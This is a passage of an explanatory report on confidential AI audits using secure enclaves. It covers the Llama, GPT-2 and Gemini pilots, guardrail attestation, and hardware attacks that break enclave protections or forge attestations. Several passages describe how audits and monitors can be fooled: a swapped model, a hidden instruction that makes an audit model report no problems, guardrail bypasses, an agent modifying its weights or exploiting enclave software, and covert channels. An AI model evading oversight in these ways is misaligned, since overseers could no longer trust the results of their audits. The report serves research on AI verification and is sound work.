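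The last stage deals with a problem that also affects cryptographic proofs, which is that a developer could pass the audit with one model and serve another. But the developer would have to serve its customers from enclaves all the time. Schnabl and colleagues' measurements come from benchmarks, so they don't show how well that would work with real customers.

The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's open 8-billion-parameter model, compressed to four bits per weight to fit the limited memory of a Nitro Enclave. They tested it on 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (summarising news articles) and ToxicChat (real users' messages to a chatbot, including a few attempts to get round its safeguards). For comparison, they ran the same compressed model on ordinary processors and a more precise version on an Nvidia L40S GPU.

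| | Enclave, 4 cores | Ordinary processor, 4 cores | Ordinary processor, 8 cores | GPU, more precise model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summaries (0 to 1) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
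| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The enclave slowed the model by only about 10 per cent. Most of the extra cost came from renting a bigger machine, because the enclave reserves some of the cores. The gap between processors and GPUs was much larger. By Schnabl and colleagues' own prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. They report 21.7 times, but that is the figure for an ordinary processor.

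The extra cost is still small in dollars. Ten thousand answers of 200 tokens would cost about $116 in the enclave, compared with $2.40 on the GPU. The delay is a bigger problem, since the same work would take more than 12 days in the enclave and less than three hours on the GPU. GPUs that support enclaves, such as the H100, should remove most of the difference. Schnabl and colleagues expected an overhead of perhaps five times on such a GPU, which seems pessimistic compared with Nvidia's figure.

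Shrinking the model also changed the scores. MMLU scores on the three processor set-ups differ by a few points, which Schnabl and colleagues attribute to randomness in the model's answers, but the GPU version scored at least 6 points higher than any of them. An attestation can prove that the small copy came from the full model, but not that the two behave alike. A developer could reasonably object to an audit that understated its product's abilities, and the same error could lead an auditor to miss dangerous ones. The toxicity figures don't show whether safety changed too, since 2.4 and 2.6 per cent amount to 12 and 13 replies out of 500.

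### Audits with several parties

An audit might involve a developer, a government institute, a company that owns the test questions, and a regulator who sees only the result. Researchers have mostly written a new protocol for each arrangement. *Cove* (2026) offers parts that auditors can combine, with one enclave's attested output becoming another's input. It describes three applications, which attach evidence of a model's capabilities to its answers, run a confidential benchmark much as Schnabl and colleagues did, and let two parties demonstrate capabilities to each other.

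*Cove* released its code and ran the confidential benchmark from start to finish on Intel TDX, using dstack, an open-source layer from the company Phala. Cloud companies supply the bare enclave, and dstack adds an operating system, key management and rules for upgrades. Audit teams don't have to build those parts themselves, but the auditor has more software to trust. *CACTEE* (Akkus and Rimac, 2026) takes a similar general approach, and outsiders can check the certificates it issues about confidential models, datasets and software. It can also certify facts about a computation that nobody can reproduce later, such as where it ran or how much energy it used.

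These prototypes are reasonably good evidence that the computation is possible, so a developer can no longer claim that an outsider must hold the weights to run a private benchmark on them. However, the Cambridge team acted as both developer and auditor, so it had no reason to withhold approval. It also used Llama, a model that anyone could download and that runs on a public program, so it had no need to hide its inference code.

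A frontier model is also far bigger. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about a terabyte, so just storing them would require 13 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Schnabl and colleagues wrote in 2025 that enclaves could not yet span several GPUs, and Trask and colleagues still list clusters of many machines as a next step. Developers' objections about model size and proprietary code are therefore more credible than a general claim that auditors can't test a model without taking it.

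### An auditor in a box

Some audits examine a company's records rather than its model, for example to check whether the company trained on personal data or reads customers' conversations for purposes beyond safety. The 2026 prototype auditor-in-a-box runs an open-weight language model inside an enclave to read the records, so no outside person has to.

The two sides write and sign a plan that lists the inputs, every program and prompt that will run, and the permitted outputs. The enclave runs nothing else. In one example, a laboratory wants to search a customer's encrypted chat logs for dangerous requests. The model compares the search instructions with the laboratory's published monitoring policy, and searches the chats only if the instructions stay within it. Ordinary code then checks the result for personal details and for groups so small that they might identify someone. A last check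 compares the result with the policy before the laboratory sees it.

The strongest protection is a limit on the output. If the plan allows only a yes or a no, a single run can reveal at most one bit, even if the model inside the enclave misbehaves. An evaluator with access to the company could choose a question, such as whether the company trains on its model's chain of thought, and have the enclave answer it once a week. That would reveal at most 52 bits in a year, which is far too little to leak a model's weights but might be enough to leak a method. If the model inside the enclave were biased toward a competitor, it could raise a false alarm whenever the company used a particular training technique, and the company might win its appeal only after the secret had leaked. Requiring a majority vote among models from several auditors would make this harder.

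Both sides can inspect an open model, but a dishonest company can also practise on a private copy until it finds a hidden instruction that makes the model report no problems. The design includes an appeals process for honest mistakes, in which a company can submit further evidence to the enclave. A public ledger records every failed attempt, so repeated attempts to get a favourable answer would be visible.

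The enclave also processes only the records it receives. A company could leave out incriminating records, and the attestation would still correctly show that the model had read everything it was given. The proposal therefore keeps a human evaluator, who returns periodically to check that the pipeline still draws on the real systems. The prototype has run sample plans in a real enclave, but its developers don't present it as ready for regular use.

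If the plan allows the model to output free text, the model may repeat or paraphrase the private material. Duddu and He trained a model to resist revealing sensitive details and added a monitor that rewrites suspicious answers. They report negligible leakage in three applications, while the model's scores on other tasks fell by less than 6 percentage points. In their tests, the data's owner had defined what was sensitive, such as certain names in a document. Trade secrets are harder to define in advance, since even a harmless-looking summary of a training run might be valuable to a competitor.

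### A valid attestation of a weak test

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* applies enclaves to a public agency that uses an AI model to help score grant applications. An attestation can show that the agency used the declared model and scoring rules on an unaltered application, but not that the score was fair. Attestations of safety audits have the same limit as cryptographic proofs, since both can be valid even when the test is weak.

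In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) measured how large this gap can be. A guardrail is a program that checks an AI agent's replies or actions and blocks unsafe ones. A company might advertise one and switch it off without users being able to tell. In the researchers' system, the company runs a public guardrail inside a Nitro Enclave, then loads its private agent into the same enclave. Each answer comes with an attestation containing a hash of the guardrail software and a hash of the question and answer.

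The researchers altered the guardrail's code 10 times, the attestation 100 times and the answer 100 times, and the user's check caught every change. Generating replies and running guardrails took 25 to 38 per cent longer inside an enclave than outside. Creating an attestation took about a tenth of a second. The server cost 18.5 times as much as a typical one that could run the agent without an enclave, but still only 19 cents an hour.

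Llama Guard 3, the safety model from Meta used as the guardrail, caught 54 per cent of the unsafe content in a mix of safe and unsafe examples from ToxicChat, and only 59 per cent of its warnings were correct. The other 46 per cent of unsafe content would get past it with a valid attestation. A malicious company could also study the guardrail for ways around it, because the guardrail has to be public for users to check its hash. The private agent might also exploit a bug in the surrounding software and run its own commands inside the enclave. Jin and colleagues advise companies not to advertise the attestation as proof of safety.

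In the experiments, the enclave held the code that called the models, but the models ran elsewhere. The agent used GPT-5.1 and the guardrail used Llama Guard, both through outside companies' APIs. The attestation established that the enclave had sent the text to the named service, but the user had to trust that service about which model had read it.

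## Pilots between developers and outside evaluators, 2024 and 2026

Unlike the Cambridge prototype, two pilots put separate organisations on either side of an enclave. OpenMined, a non-profit that writes open-source software for computing on private data, built the software for both. It worked with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) in 2024, and with Google DeepMind and three outside bodies in the summer of 2026.

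### A rehearsal with GPT-2

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the 2024 pilot, which used no secret material. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public model, in place of one of its own. The institute supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, in place of a confidential test. The participants treated both as if they were secret to find out how two organisations would agree on a computation that neither could fully see.

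Each organisation ran PySyft, OpenMined's software, on its own small cluster of machines, which held its asset and controlled who could use it. Another copy of PySyft ran inside an enclave on Microsoft's Azure cloud, with an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100. To connect the three, the participants had to change firewall rules and approve each other's traffic.

Each side also uploaded a mock version of its asset. A researcher from either organisation could write evaluation code against the mocks and submit it with policies limiting the inputs, outputs and conditions of the run. Staff at both organisations then reviewed the code, checked the enclave if they wanted to, and signed. PySyft moved the assets into the enclave, ran the code, sent the result to the researcher who proposed the test, and shut the enclave down. Both sides could read a log of every action.

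With everyone on the same call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the assets, running the code and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the other 27 minutes or so writing, reading and approving.

Those 71 seconds are about 4 per cent of the total, but this share is a poor guide to a real audit. Ten thousand questions to a large model would take much longer to run than this five-row test of a tiny model, and perhaps no longer to approve. The 27 minutes are more informative, though they are probably a minimum, since everyone was available and nobody had anything to lose. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues meant to judge the pilot partly by how long each organisation needed to get permission to take part, but the only time they report is the length of the call.

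The outside researcher could also see GPT-2's whole architecture. This was harmless because GPT-2 was public, but a company with an unpublished design would object, and the team listed hiding the architecture as future work. OpenMined later acknowledged, in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, that the 2024 pilot had not reached the main goal of protecting two organisations' real confidential assets. The pilot did show that two organisations could agree on code to run even when each could veto it.

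### Gemini and questions no model had seen

Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a real product, for the second pilot. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, tested it with questions from MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran another evaluation with its own private questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore. The partners have published very little about the Singapore test beyond its subject.

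They were mainly worried about benchmark contamination, in which test questions leak into training. In the technical report on the pilot, Trask and colleagues cite evidence that roughly half of 31 models were trained on leaked questions. MINT Research's newsletter *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that the cited study's abstract mentions "substantial instances" but gives no fraction, so "half" is Trask and colleagues' interpretation.

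AVERI took its questions from the reserve set of AILuminate, MLCommons' safety benchmark, and no model had processed them before. They covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The suppliers had written them under non-disclosure terms, and MLCommons had not shared them widely even within the working groups that defined the hazards.

Trask and colleagues describe a procedure with seven steps:

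1. The developer gathers its weights and inference code, the evaluator gathers its questions and evaluation code, and they confirm that they want to work together.
2. One of them launches a GPU enclave and pays for it. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
3. Each side asks the enclave for a signed hash of the software it is running.
4. If the two sets of code have to fit together closely, each side can upload a mock model or benchmark for the other to practise on. With a standard interface they can skip this.
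5. Each side uploads its code, blacking out parts if it wants to, along with its real weights or questions.
6. Each side receives the other's redacted code, with an attestation that the hidden parts call only functions on the allow-list. It reviews the code and decides whether to approve it.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and releases the result to one side or both, as they agreed beforehand.

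In step 5, the real weights and questions enter the enclave before either side has approved the other's code. Until step 6, their safety depends entirely on the software the participants checked in step 3.

The pilot ran in a Google Cloud enclave with an Intel processor and a single 80-gigabyte H100. Google loaded the weights uncompressed, which avoided the loss of accuracy that the Cambridge prototype had.

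AVERI alone encrypted the questions and decrypted the replies, and its staff graded them, so the pilot probably didn't test the part of the design in which an evaluator's hidden scoring code runs beside the model. MINT Research reports that AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale numbers, and that it took no payment for the work. AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies but accepts credits for using their models, including from Google DeepMind.

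### Results, timings and attack tests

Neither pilot published much that an outsider could check:

| | 2024 pilot | 2026 pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Model's score | Not published | Not published |
| Time taken | 28 min 3 s, including 1 min 11 s for transfer and computation | Not published |
| Extra computing work in the enclave | "Under 5%", cited | "Under 5%", cited from Nvidia |
| Attempts to break the protection | None described | None described |

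Trask and colleagues took the figure of under 5 per cent from a 2023 Nvidia blog post, not from either pilot. It may well hold for Gemini, but the partners published no comparison of Flash-Lite inside and outside the enclave.

Leaving out the score is excusable in a trial of a method, but leaving out the times is harder to understand. Google might worry that the model's speed would reveal something about its design. The number of weeks its lawyers spent on the agreement would not, and it would help the next developer or regulator more than anything else in the report.

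The pilot included no attack tests, which matters most for the trade-secret argument. The evaluators did not try to extract the weights, and Google did not try to read the questions. The pilot shows that the software ran and that both sides were satisfied with it, but not that it would have prevented theft.

### How much AVERI had to trust Google

Google owned both the model under test and the cloud that hosted it. Trask and colleagues don't specify which partner launched the enclave and could therefore shut it down. They do openly describe how the pilot fell short of their design, and each shortfall made AVERI more reliant on Google.

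The allow-list requires Gemini to use only public functions, but rewriting it to do so was too big an engineering job for the project. Some proprietary code therefore stayed in, and AVERI knowingly accepted that it could neither inspect this code nor check it against the list. The model server exchanged data with the other software through a local channel on the same machine, which suggests that it didn't need a network, but the allow-list was meant to let AVERI verify this for itself.

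The operating system inside the enclave raised a similar problem. Google publishes the system's source code and expected hashes, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build takes private signing keys as an input, so nobody outside Google can rebuild the system and confirm that the hash matches.

Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report, so part of the evidence that Google couldn't read the questions came from Google.

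Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The technical report supports a weaker claim, that Google could not have seen the prompts by accident and would probably have had to go to some trouble to see them on purpose. The pilot is still useful because much contamination is presumably accidental, and it protects well against that. It protects less well against a developer determined to cheat, which would concern an auditor most.

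The rehearsal with GPT-2 handled this better. Microsoft hosted the enclave, and Microsoft and Nvidia checked the attestation, so neither Anthropic nor the institute had to rely on the other's computers. Google and AVERI could do the same by renting a machine from a third company, but Google would then take on more risk by loading its weights onto hardware it doesn't own. AVERI could instead check the signatures from Intel and Nvidia without going through Google's services, which would reveal none of Google's secrets. Either way, the proprietary code would remain a problem.

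The partners also wrote the main accounts of the pilot. Half of the technical report's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation, including the lead author, Andrew Trask, who also lists OpenMined. OpenMined thanks Google for early funding but credits the recent work mainly to a multi-year commitment from the charitable funder Coefficient Giving. These ties don't make the accounts wrong, and the accounts include most of the evidence against their own headline claim. However, no outside security team has yet published a check of the claims.

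### Which secrets were at stake

In 2026 a leak would have harmed the evaluators most, because MLCommons would have had to retire the reserve questions if Google had seen them. If the protection worked, AVERI can reuse the questions on the next Gemini model, or on a competitor's, and compare the results.

Google's weights were real trade secrets too, but they never left Google's cloud. AVERI sent questions and read replies, as any customer can through an ordinary API without seeing the weights, so the enclave mostly added protection for AVERI's secrets. The pilot is therefore encouraging for evaluators who worry about exposing their secrets to developers, but only indirect evidence for developers who worry about exposing theirs to evaluators.

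It removes one reason to ask a developer for its weights, but developers were already refusing that request. As far as Trask and colleagues know, no outside evaluator has received a frontier model's weights to protect a benchmark.

Google also chose a fairly low-risk model. It had described Flash-Lite as the fastest and cheapest of the Gemini 2.5 family, and had made it generally available in July 2025, a year before the pilot. Even so, the pilot tested an organisation's willingness to accept risk much more than using GPT-2 did, because GPT-2 was public and would have given security, legal and engineering staff little to worry about. OpenMined thanks Google's staff in those roles for engaging seriously with the new system.

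The publications revealed that Flash-Lite runs on one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, which gives competitors a rough upper limit on the size of its weights. Google presumably decided that this didn't matter for an older model, but it might decide otherwise for a new one. AVERI also had to decide how much to reveal in its confidential report. Google would need to know what had gone wrong to fix a failure, but the more precisely AVERI described the failure, the more it would reveal about the question that caused it.

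### Audits that need more than answers

Both pilots ran a model on questions and collected its output. Trask and colleagues list other evaluation work that requires the weights, including training probes on activations, steering the model's internal states and checking the probability of each token. Neither pilot tried any of these. Goyal and colleagues found that a hidden layer helped most in detecting lies and manipulated answers, so the pilots left out the access that matters most when an auditor suspects deception.

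In principle, an enclave could let an auditor run tests on a model's activations without seeing them. The researcher in the 2024 pilot could submit any Python program, so the program could have included a lie detector that read GPT-2's activations and released only a score. This is harder when the architecture is secret, because the auditor has to know enough about the model's layers to choose which to read. Trask and colleagues include software that masks the architecture in their next milestone.

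Advance approval also works better for audits with a fixed list of questions, which need only one approval, than for exploratory audits, in which the auditor changes the test after each result. Under these rules, both sides must sign again each time the code changes. At the pace of the 2024 call, twenty rounds would take about nine hours, with staff from both organisations present throughout. Later rounds would probably go faster because the reviewers would have less new code to read, but the auditor would still have to tell the developer about each idea before trying it.

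A developer might prefer this because its staff would see every program before it accessed the weights. But it weakens the double-blind arrangement, since a developer that sees how an auditor's code changes can guess what the auditor suspects. The auditor could hide the parts that reveal its suspicions, but then the developer would have to approve code it can't read.

### Legal agreements and code review

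Trask and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck has shifted from computing to "the procedural overhead and human coordination required for legal agreements and code review". This is plausible and matches what the participants said in 2024, but the evidence is thin. The report gives no figures for the hours spent on the 2026 pilot and refers back to the earlier one, where the computation was so small that almost any other step would have taken longer.

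The case study *Designing for Secure Enclave Collaboration* offers some independent support. Between 2021 and 2023, a designer who had led OpenMined's PyGrid platform interviewed people at AI laboratories, non-profits and universities, among others. The interviewees were keen on enclaves but struggled to work out what the technical guarantees meant for their own organisations. Even when the protections worked as intended, collaborations ran into trouble over who could approve what and how the agreed policies would be enforced. The designer responded by prototyping screens where non-technical staff could see a test's purpose, discuss it and vote.

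Participants in the GPT-2 pilot had complaints similar to those of the interface designer, who may be inclined by profession to find interface problems. They said the process exposed a lot of technical detail, and they wanted something like the padlock icon that web browsers show for a secure connection. Trask and colleagues made the padlock their long-term goal.

A padlock icon could spare people from checking hashes and certificates, but it would not show whether a program does what both sides agreed to, which is what matters to a developer guarding its methods. OpenMined also lists more ordinary obstacles, such as organisations that update their software at different times or have conflicting rules about which systems they trust. The parties could reduce many of these problems by doing a second audit on the same terms as the first.

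The difficulty of negotiating an audit is a weaker objection to mandatory audits than it first appears. Two organisations negotiating a novel pilot have to settle everything themselves, whereas a regulator could publish standard contracts, a standard enclave and a deadline for code review. Developers could then object to particular terms, but they would have a harder time arguing that the negotiations made an audit impractical.

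### The agreement between NIST and OpenMined

In March 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US federal standards agency NIST, signed a research agreement with OpenMined. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), the two will use PySyft and its successors to evaluate AI systems when the model, data or benchmark has to stay confidential. The results are meant to inform voluntary standards and best practices.

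The announcement doesn't name any developer that has agreed to take part. It gives AI's effect on workers' productivity as an example of what the research might measure, which is quite different from testing whether a frontier model is dangerous. It also emphasizes access to sensitive real-world data as much as access to secret models.

Neither partner appears to have published any results by early December 2026. Eight months is not long for a government research agreement. CAISI signed a similar one with Scale AI in February 2025, and the first benchmark from that agreement, a set of 600 chemistry questions, appeared only in October 2026, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. (The title spells the acronym with an extra "S" because the government had recently renamed the centre.) Meanwhile, the centre has kept testing models by simpler means.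 NIST lists an April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose weights anyone can download, so the centre did not need an enclave to keep its questions private.

The agreement is evidence that a government body thinks the method is worth studying, but it does not yet add to what the two pilots showed about whether the method protects a company's secrets.

### Larger models and agents

Flash-Lite fitted on one GPU, but the most capable models would need a cluster. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warned in 2024 that larger clusters could leak proprietary information in new ways, such as through the timing of messages between GPUs. A developer asked to put its largest model in an enclave could truthfully say that no published pilot has done anything similar.

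The pilots also left out agents, which are models that use tools and work through long tasks. An auditor testing whether an agent can break into a network has to give it a network to attack. If the agent runs in an enclave that blocks outgoing traffic, the simulated network would have to fit in the same enclave or run in others connected to it. The isolation might be an advantage, since an agent in such a test shouldn't be able to reach the internet.

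Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could also make these tests safer by halting the machine if a model tried to alter its weights or the software containing it, because the enclave's hash would no longer match the attestation. This doesn't follow from the mechanism they describe, which hashes each layer of software as it loads. A change made while the software was running would go unnoticed unless something kept measuring the software and could stop the machine. Engineers could build that, but neither pilot tested it.

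### When the developer is unwilling

Under the seven-step procedure, either side can stop the audit by declining to approve the other's code, and whoever launched the enclave can switch it off. These vetoes protect trade secrets well. Google and Anthropic volunteered for the pilots, but in a compulsory audit a developer could use the vetoes to delay until the model was already on sale. PySyft's log might show who had caused the delay, but a law would still have to set a deadline and a penalty.

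Trask and colleagues also do not describe any check that the weights in the enclave were the ones Google's customers used. Because Flash-Lite was already a public product, AVERI could have checked this roughly by sending the same ordinary questions to the enclave and the public service and comparing the replies. This would not work for an unreleased model, which has no public version to compare.

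MINT Research reports that Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits from January 2028 and publish summaries of them. Carly Tryens of AVERI, which supported the bill, argues that such rules require security and privacy but give little guidance on how to achieve them. She wants policymakers to be ambitious in requiring deep access by secure means. The Gemini pilot is a reasonable template for the part of such an audit that puts confidential questions to a finished model.

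Until such laws take effect, evaluators depend on developers' goodwill. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between them in the absence of uniform rules. In September 2026, the British institute that took part in the GPT-2 pilot wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Press reports that month said the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. A better way of hiding the weights would not have removed this reported obstacle. In October, the British AI minister said that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, under voluntary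 agreements.

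## Attacks on enclaves and leaks through an audit's results

Neither pilot included an attempted theft, so the evidence about theft has to come from security researchers who attack enclaves. In 2025 and 2026, they broke protections on Intel and AMD server processors, and in one case passed Nvidia's attestation checks on a machine with no protection. Most of these attacks required physical access to the server or full control of its software, so the risk to an audit depends on who possesses or controls the server.

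### Reading memory from outside the chip

A processor encrypts an enclave's data before sending it to the memory chips. Early enclaves on personal computers encrypted the same data differently each time. According to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), chip makers dropped this on servers when they raised the protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. On current server chips, the same data at the same address produces the same ciphertext until the encryption key changes. Someone watching the traffic can't read the data but can see when a value repeats. If a program repeatedly chooses from a short list of values based on a secret key, the pattern of repeats can reveal that secret key.

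Large protected memory is also what lets a language model fit inside an enclave, so the weakness came with the feature that audits need.

An attacker can watch the traffic by putting an interposer, a small circuit board, between the memory and the rest of the machine. Researchers published three attacks of this kind in autumn 2025. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM. KU Leuven says the device cost less than 50 euros, works on both Intel and AMD servers and leaves no trace. It both watches and tampers with memory addresses, and Intel confirms that this let the researchers read and write memory that SGX was supposed to protect. A team from Georgia Tech and Purdue built WireTap, which only watches the traffic. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* puts its cost at under $1,000 in second-hand parts. The team extracted the keys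 that SGX machines use to sign attestations, and told The Hacker News (2025) that a thief could use them to "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware".

Both attacks worked only on servers with an older type of memory, DDR4. The WireTap team then extended its method to the newer DDR5 in an attack called TEE.fail. Earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues again spent less than $1,000. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) notes that the attacker must also compromise the operating system's kernel, which someone who owns the machine can do. The researchers took a signing key from an Intel machine that passed Intel's checks as fully up to date. With it they could sign a false report that any program was running in a genuine enclave. On AMD's newest chips, they extracted signing keys from software inside a protected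 virtual machine, despite a feature that AMD had added to hide ciphertext from the host.

Researchers passed Nvidia's attestation check while running their work unprotected by presenting a genuine attestation from a GPU in another computer as their own. They did not need to break the GPU itself. They did this to applications built on dstack, the open-source layer that *Cove* used for its confidential benchmark.

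For an audit, a stolen signing key is probably worse than a view of the memory traffic. Intel describes WireTap as a way of reading data with few possible values, and model weights are billions of varied numbers, so the attack may not expose them. But an auditor with a stolen key could pass off an ordinary computer as an enclave and receive the developer's weights in readable form. A developer with a stolen key could collect the auditor's questions, or run a safer model and falsely certify that it had run the real one.

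Intel and AMD do not plan to fix the underlying weakness. Intel notes that it said in 2021 that its memory encryption gave limited protection against people with physical access, and it won't issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a security flaw. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position on TEE.fail, and its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* does so on a memory attack reported by researchers from KU Leuven and elsewhere.

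Chipmakers treat physical attacks as out of scope partly because they can't easily fix them. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them no microcode update could change the memory encryption on existing chips. Intel recommends an integrity setting on its newer server chips to protect against tampering like Battering RAM, but doesn't claim that it stops an attacker who only watches memory traffic. AMD has sometimes released updates that help against attacks it considers out of scope. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists fixes from December 2025 for a physical attack on the security processor inside its server chips.

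Vendors can fairly tell a cloud customer that physical attacks are out of scope, because they never promised to protect against someone with a circuit board and unsupervised access to the server. That answer doesn't help two parties who distrust each other when one of them owns the server.

### Attacks by whoever controls the software

Enclaves are supposed to stop a dishonest administrator who controls everything on the server except the chip, so a successful attack by such a person is more damaging to claims about enclave security. Tom's Hardware describes one called Fabricked, from a paper at the 2026 USENIX Security conference. It exploits flaws in how AMD processors route memory traffic during startup, letting a malicious cloud host read and change a protected virtual machine's memory and forge its attestations. The researchers reported that the attack worked every time and needed no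 physical access.

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, attacked the system that is supposed to stop a machine from hiding outdated firmware. AMD derives the signing key for each firmware version from a root secret by hashing it repeatedly. In simplified form,

s₂₅₄ = H(s₂₅₅), s₂₅₃ = H(s₂₅₄), and so on down,

where s₂₅₅ is the root secret and firmware version 10 receives only s₁₀. Since nobody can run a hash backwards, a machine with version 10 can work out the secret for version 9 but not for version 11. An attacker who breaks into old firmware therefore can't sign reports as if it were new.

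The scheme fails if the attacker gets s₂₅₅. Shen and Qin extracted it using software alone on Milan, the first generation of AMD chips to support SEV-SNP. They needed complete control of the host, including the ability to replace its firmware, but SEV-SNP is meant to protect against an attacker with that much control. They could then forge a valid report for any firmware version, so an attestation from these chips no longer proves that the machine has been patched. Their attack began with a flaw that AMD had acknowledged in 2021 without technical details. AMD confirmed in 2026 that the flaw was exploitable, asked them not to disclose it until 12 May, and issued a security brief. The attack is a good reason for an auditor or a developer to refuse to use Milan servers, and a weaker reason to refuse newer ones, which Shen and Qin did not break.

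AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* describes another flaw, which could let a malicious host change an undocumented setting and corrupt part of a protected program's working memory. AMD has released mitigations, so anyone who relies on an enclave has to track such notices and reject machines that haven't installed the fixes.

Side channels are harder to patch. They are patterns outside the encrypted data, such as timing or the order in which a program accesses memory, that reveal something about the data. TDXRay, a tool that researchers built in 2026, lets a host trace which parts of memory an Intel-protected virtual machine uses. An AMD document, also titled *TDXRay*, calls such techniques already known and out of scope for AMD's own chips, and advises programmers to write code whose behaviour doesn't depend on secrets. That is standard practice for encryption software,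 but an inference engine that skips unnecessary work to save money will often behave differently for different inputs. *SparSEEty* (2026) exploits such shortcuts to extract tokens from software that serves language models. An auditor with secret questions has more reason to worry about this than a developer does.

Developers also have to consider attacks on model weights. The blog Unmitigated Risk's timeline of enclave attacks includes HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted weights through patterns in ciphertext.

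*PAGE404* (2026) tested an Nvidia GH200, which combines a processor and a GPU, with the GPU divided into partitions for separate customers. A spy in one partition could tell which of ten programs was running in another with 94 per cent accuracy. Two cooperating programs in different partitions could also exchange messages through a covert channel, a route not designed for communication, at up to 15,500 bits a second with about 5 per cent errors. Nvidia acknowledged the findings. The experiment tested the isolation between partitions, not Nvidia's confidential-computing mode, so it doesn't show that the GPU protection in the Gemini pilot would fail. The results would matter to a developer that ran an auditor's code on a GPU shared with other work.

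### Who holds the machine

*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's technology, includes whoever physically hosts the hardware among the parties users have to trust. In an audit, the host could be the developer, the auditor or a third company.

If the developer hosts the enclave, the weights never leave its premises, and a broken enclave exposes nothing the developer didn't already have to protect. The auditor bears the risk, since the developer might read the questions or forge the report. TEE.fail is therefore a poor reason for a developer to refuse an audit on its own servers, but the auditor could cite it to demand more than an attestation, especially in an arrangement like the 2026 pilot, where AVERI had to trust Google's cloud.

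If the auditor hosts the enclave, the developer's objection is much stronger. Its weights would sit in a machine that a party it distrusts could open, and the equipment to attack that machine might cost less than $1,000. The attacker might also be someone outside the auditor's staff, and a small non-profit probably couldn't guard a server room as well as a large cloud company does. I don't expect any frontier developer to accept this arrangement for its best model, and based on the published evidence, it would be right to refuse.

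Running an audit in a third company's cloud keeps the hardware away from both the auditor and the developer, but not from the cloud company's staff. KU Leuven mentions that an attacker could gain access to a motherboard through data-centre maintenance workers or government surveillance. With Fabricked, a dishonest host would not need physical access. Still, a cloud audit adds little risk for a developer that already rents servers in the same cloud, but more for one that keeps its best model only in its own buildings.

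The forged attestations create a further problem, which is that the auditor or developer may believe a machine is in a guarded data centre when it is actually under somebody's desk. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, proposes a check:

1. The organisation that runs the data centre reads the unique identifier of each of its processors from evidence that the chip maker has signed.
2. It issues a certificate for each identifier, signed with its own key, and can revoke the certificate if it sells the machine or suspects an attack.
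3. Anyone who receives an attestation also checks that the identifier in it matches one of these certificates.

Even an attacker with a stolen key fails this check, because the chip maker's certificate ties the key to the processor it came from. Sakurai's prototype handles Intel, AMD and Arm attestations, and in tests on rented Intel machines each operation took less than 10 milliseconds. Intel has a similar system for its own chips, and Chuang and colleagues say that several blockchain projects are adopting checks on location or on specific processors. These checks do not stop an attacker inside the trusted organisation, a threat Sakurai leaves out of scope. Physical security then depends on whether both sides trust a particular company to guard its building, and companies already have contracts, inspections and insurance for that.

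Sakurai doesn't expect a robust hardware fix soon. Intel's PC version of SGX varied its encryption with every write and resisted this class of attack, but Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow.

### An assessment for treaties

In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) assessed whether countries could use enclaves, also called trusted execution environments (TEEs), to check each other's compliance with a treaty restricting advanced AI. This is a harder job for enclaves than an external audit, because an inspected government would hold its own chips, could put pressure on the companies that make them, and might have years to prepare. Gloria Z wrote the paper during a fellowship at MIRI, a research non-profit that has drafted such a treaty, but it doesn't necessarily represent MIRI's views.

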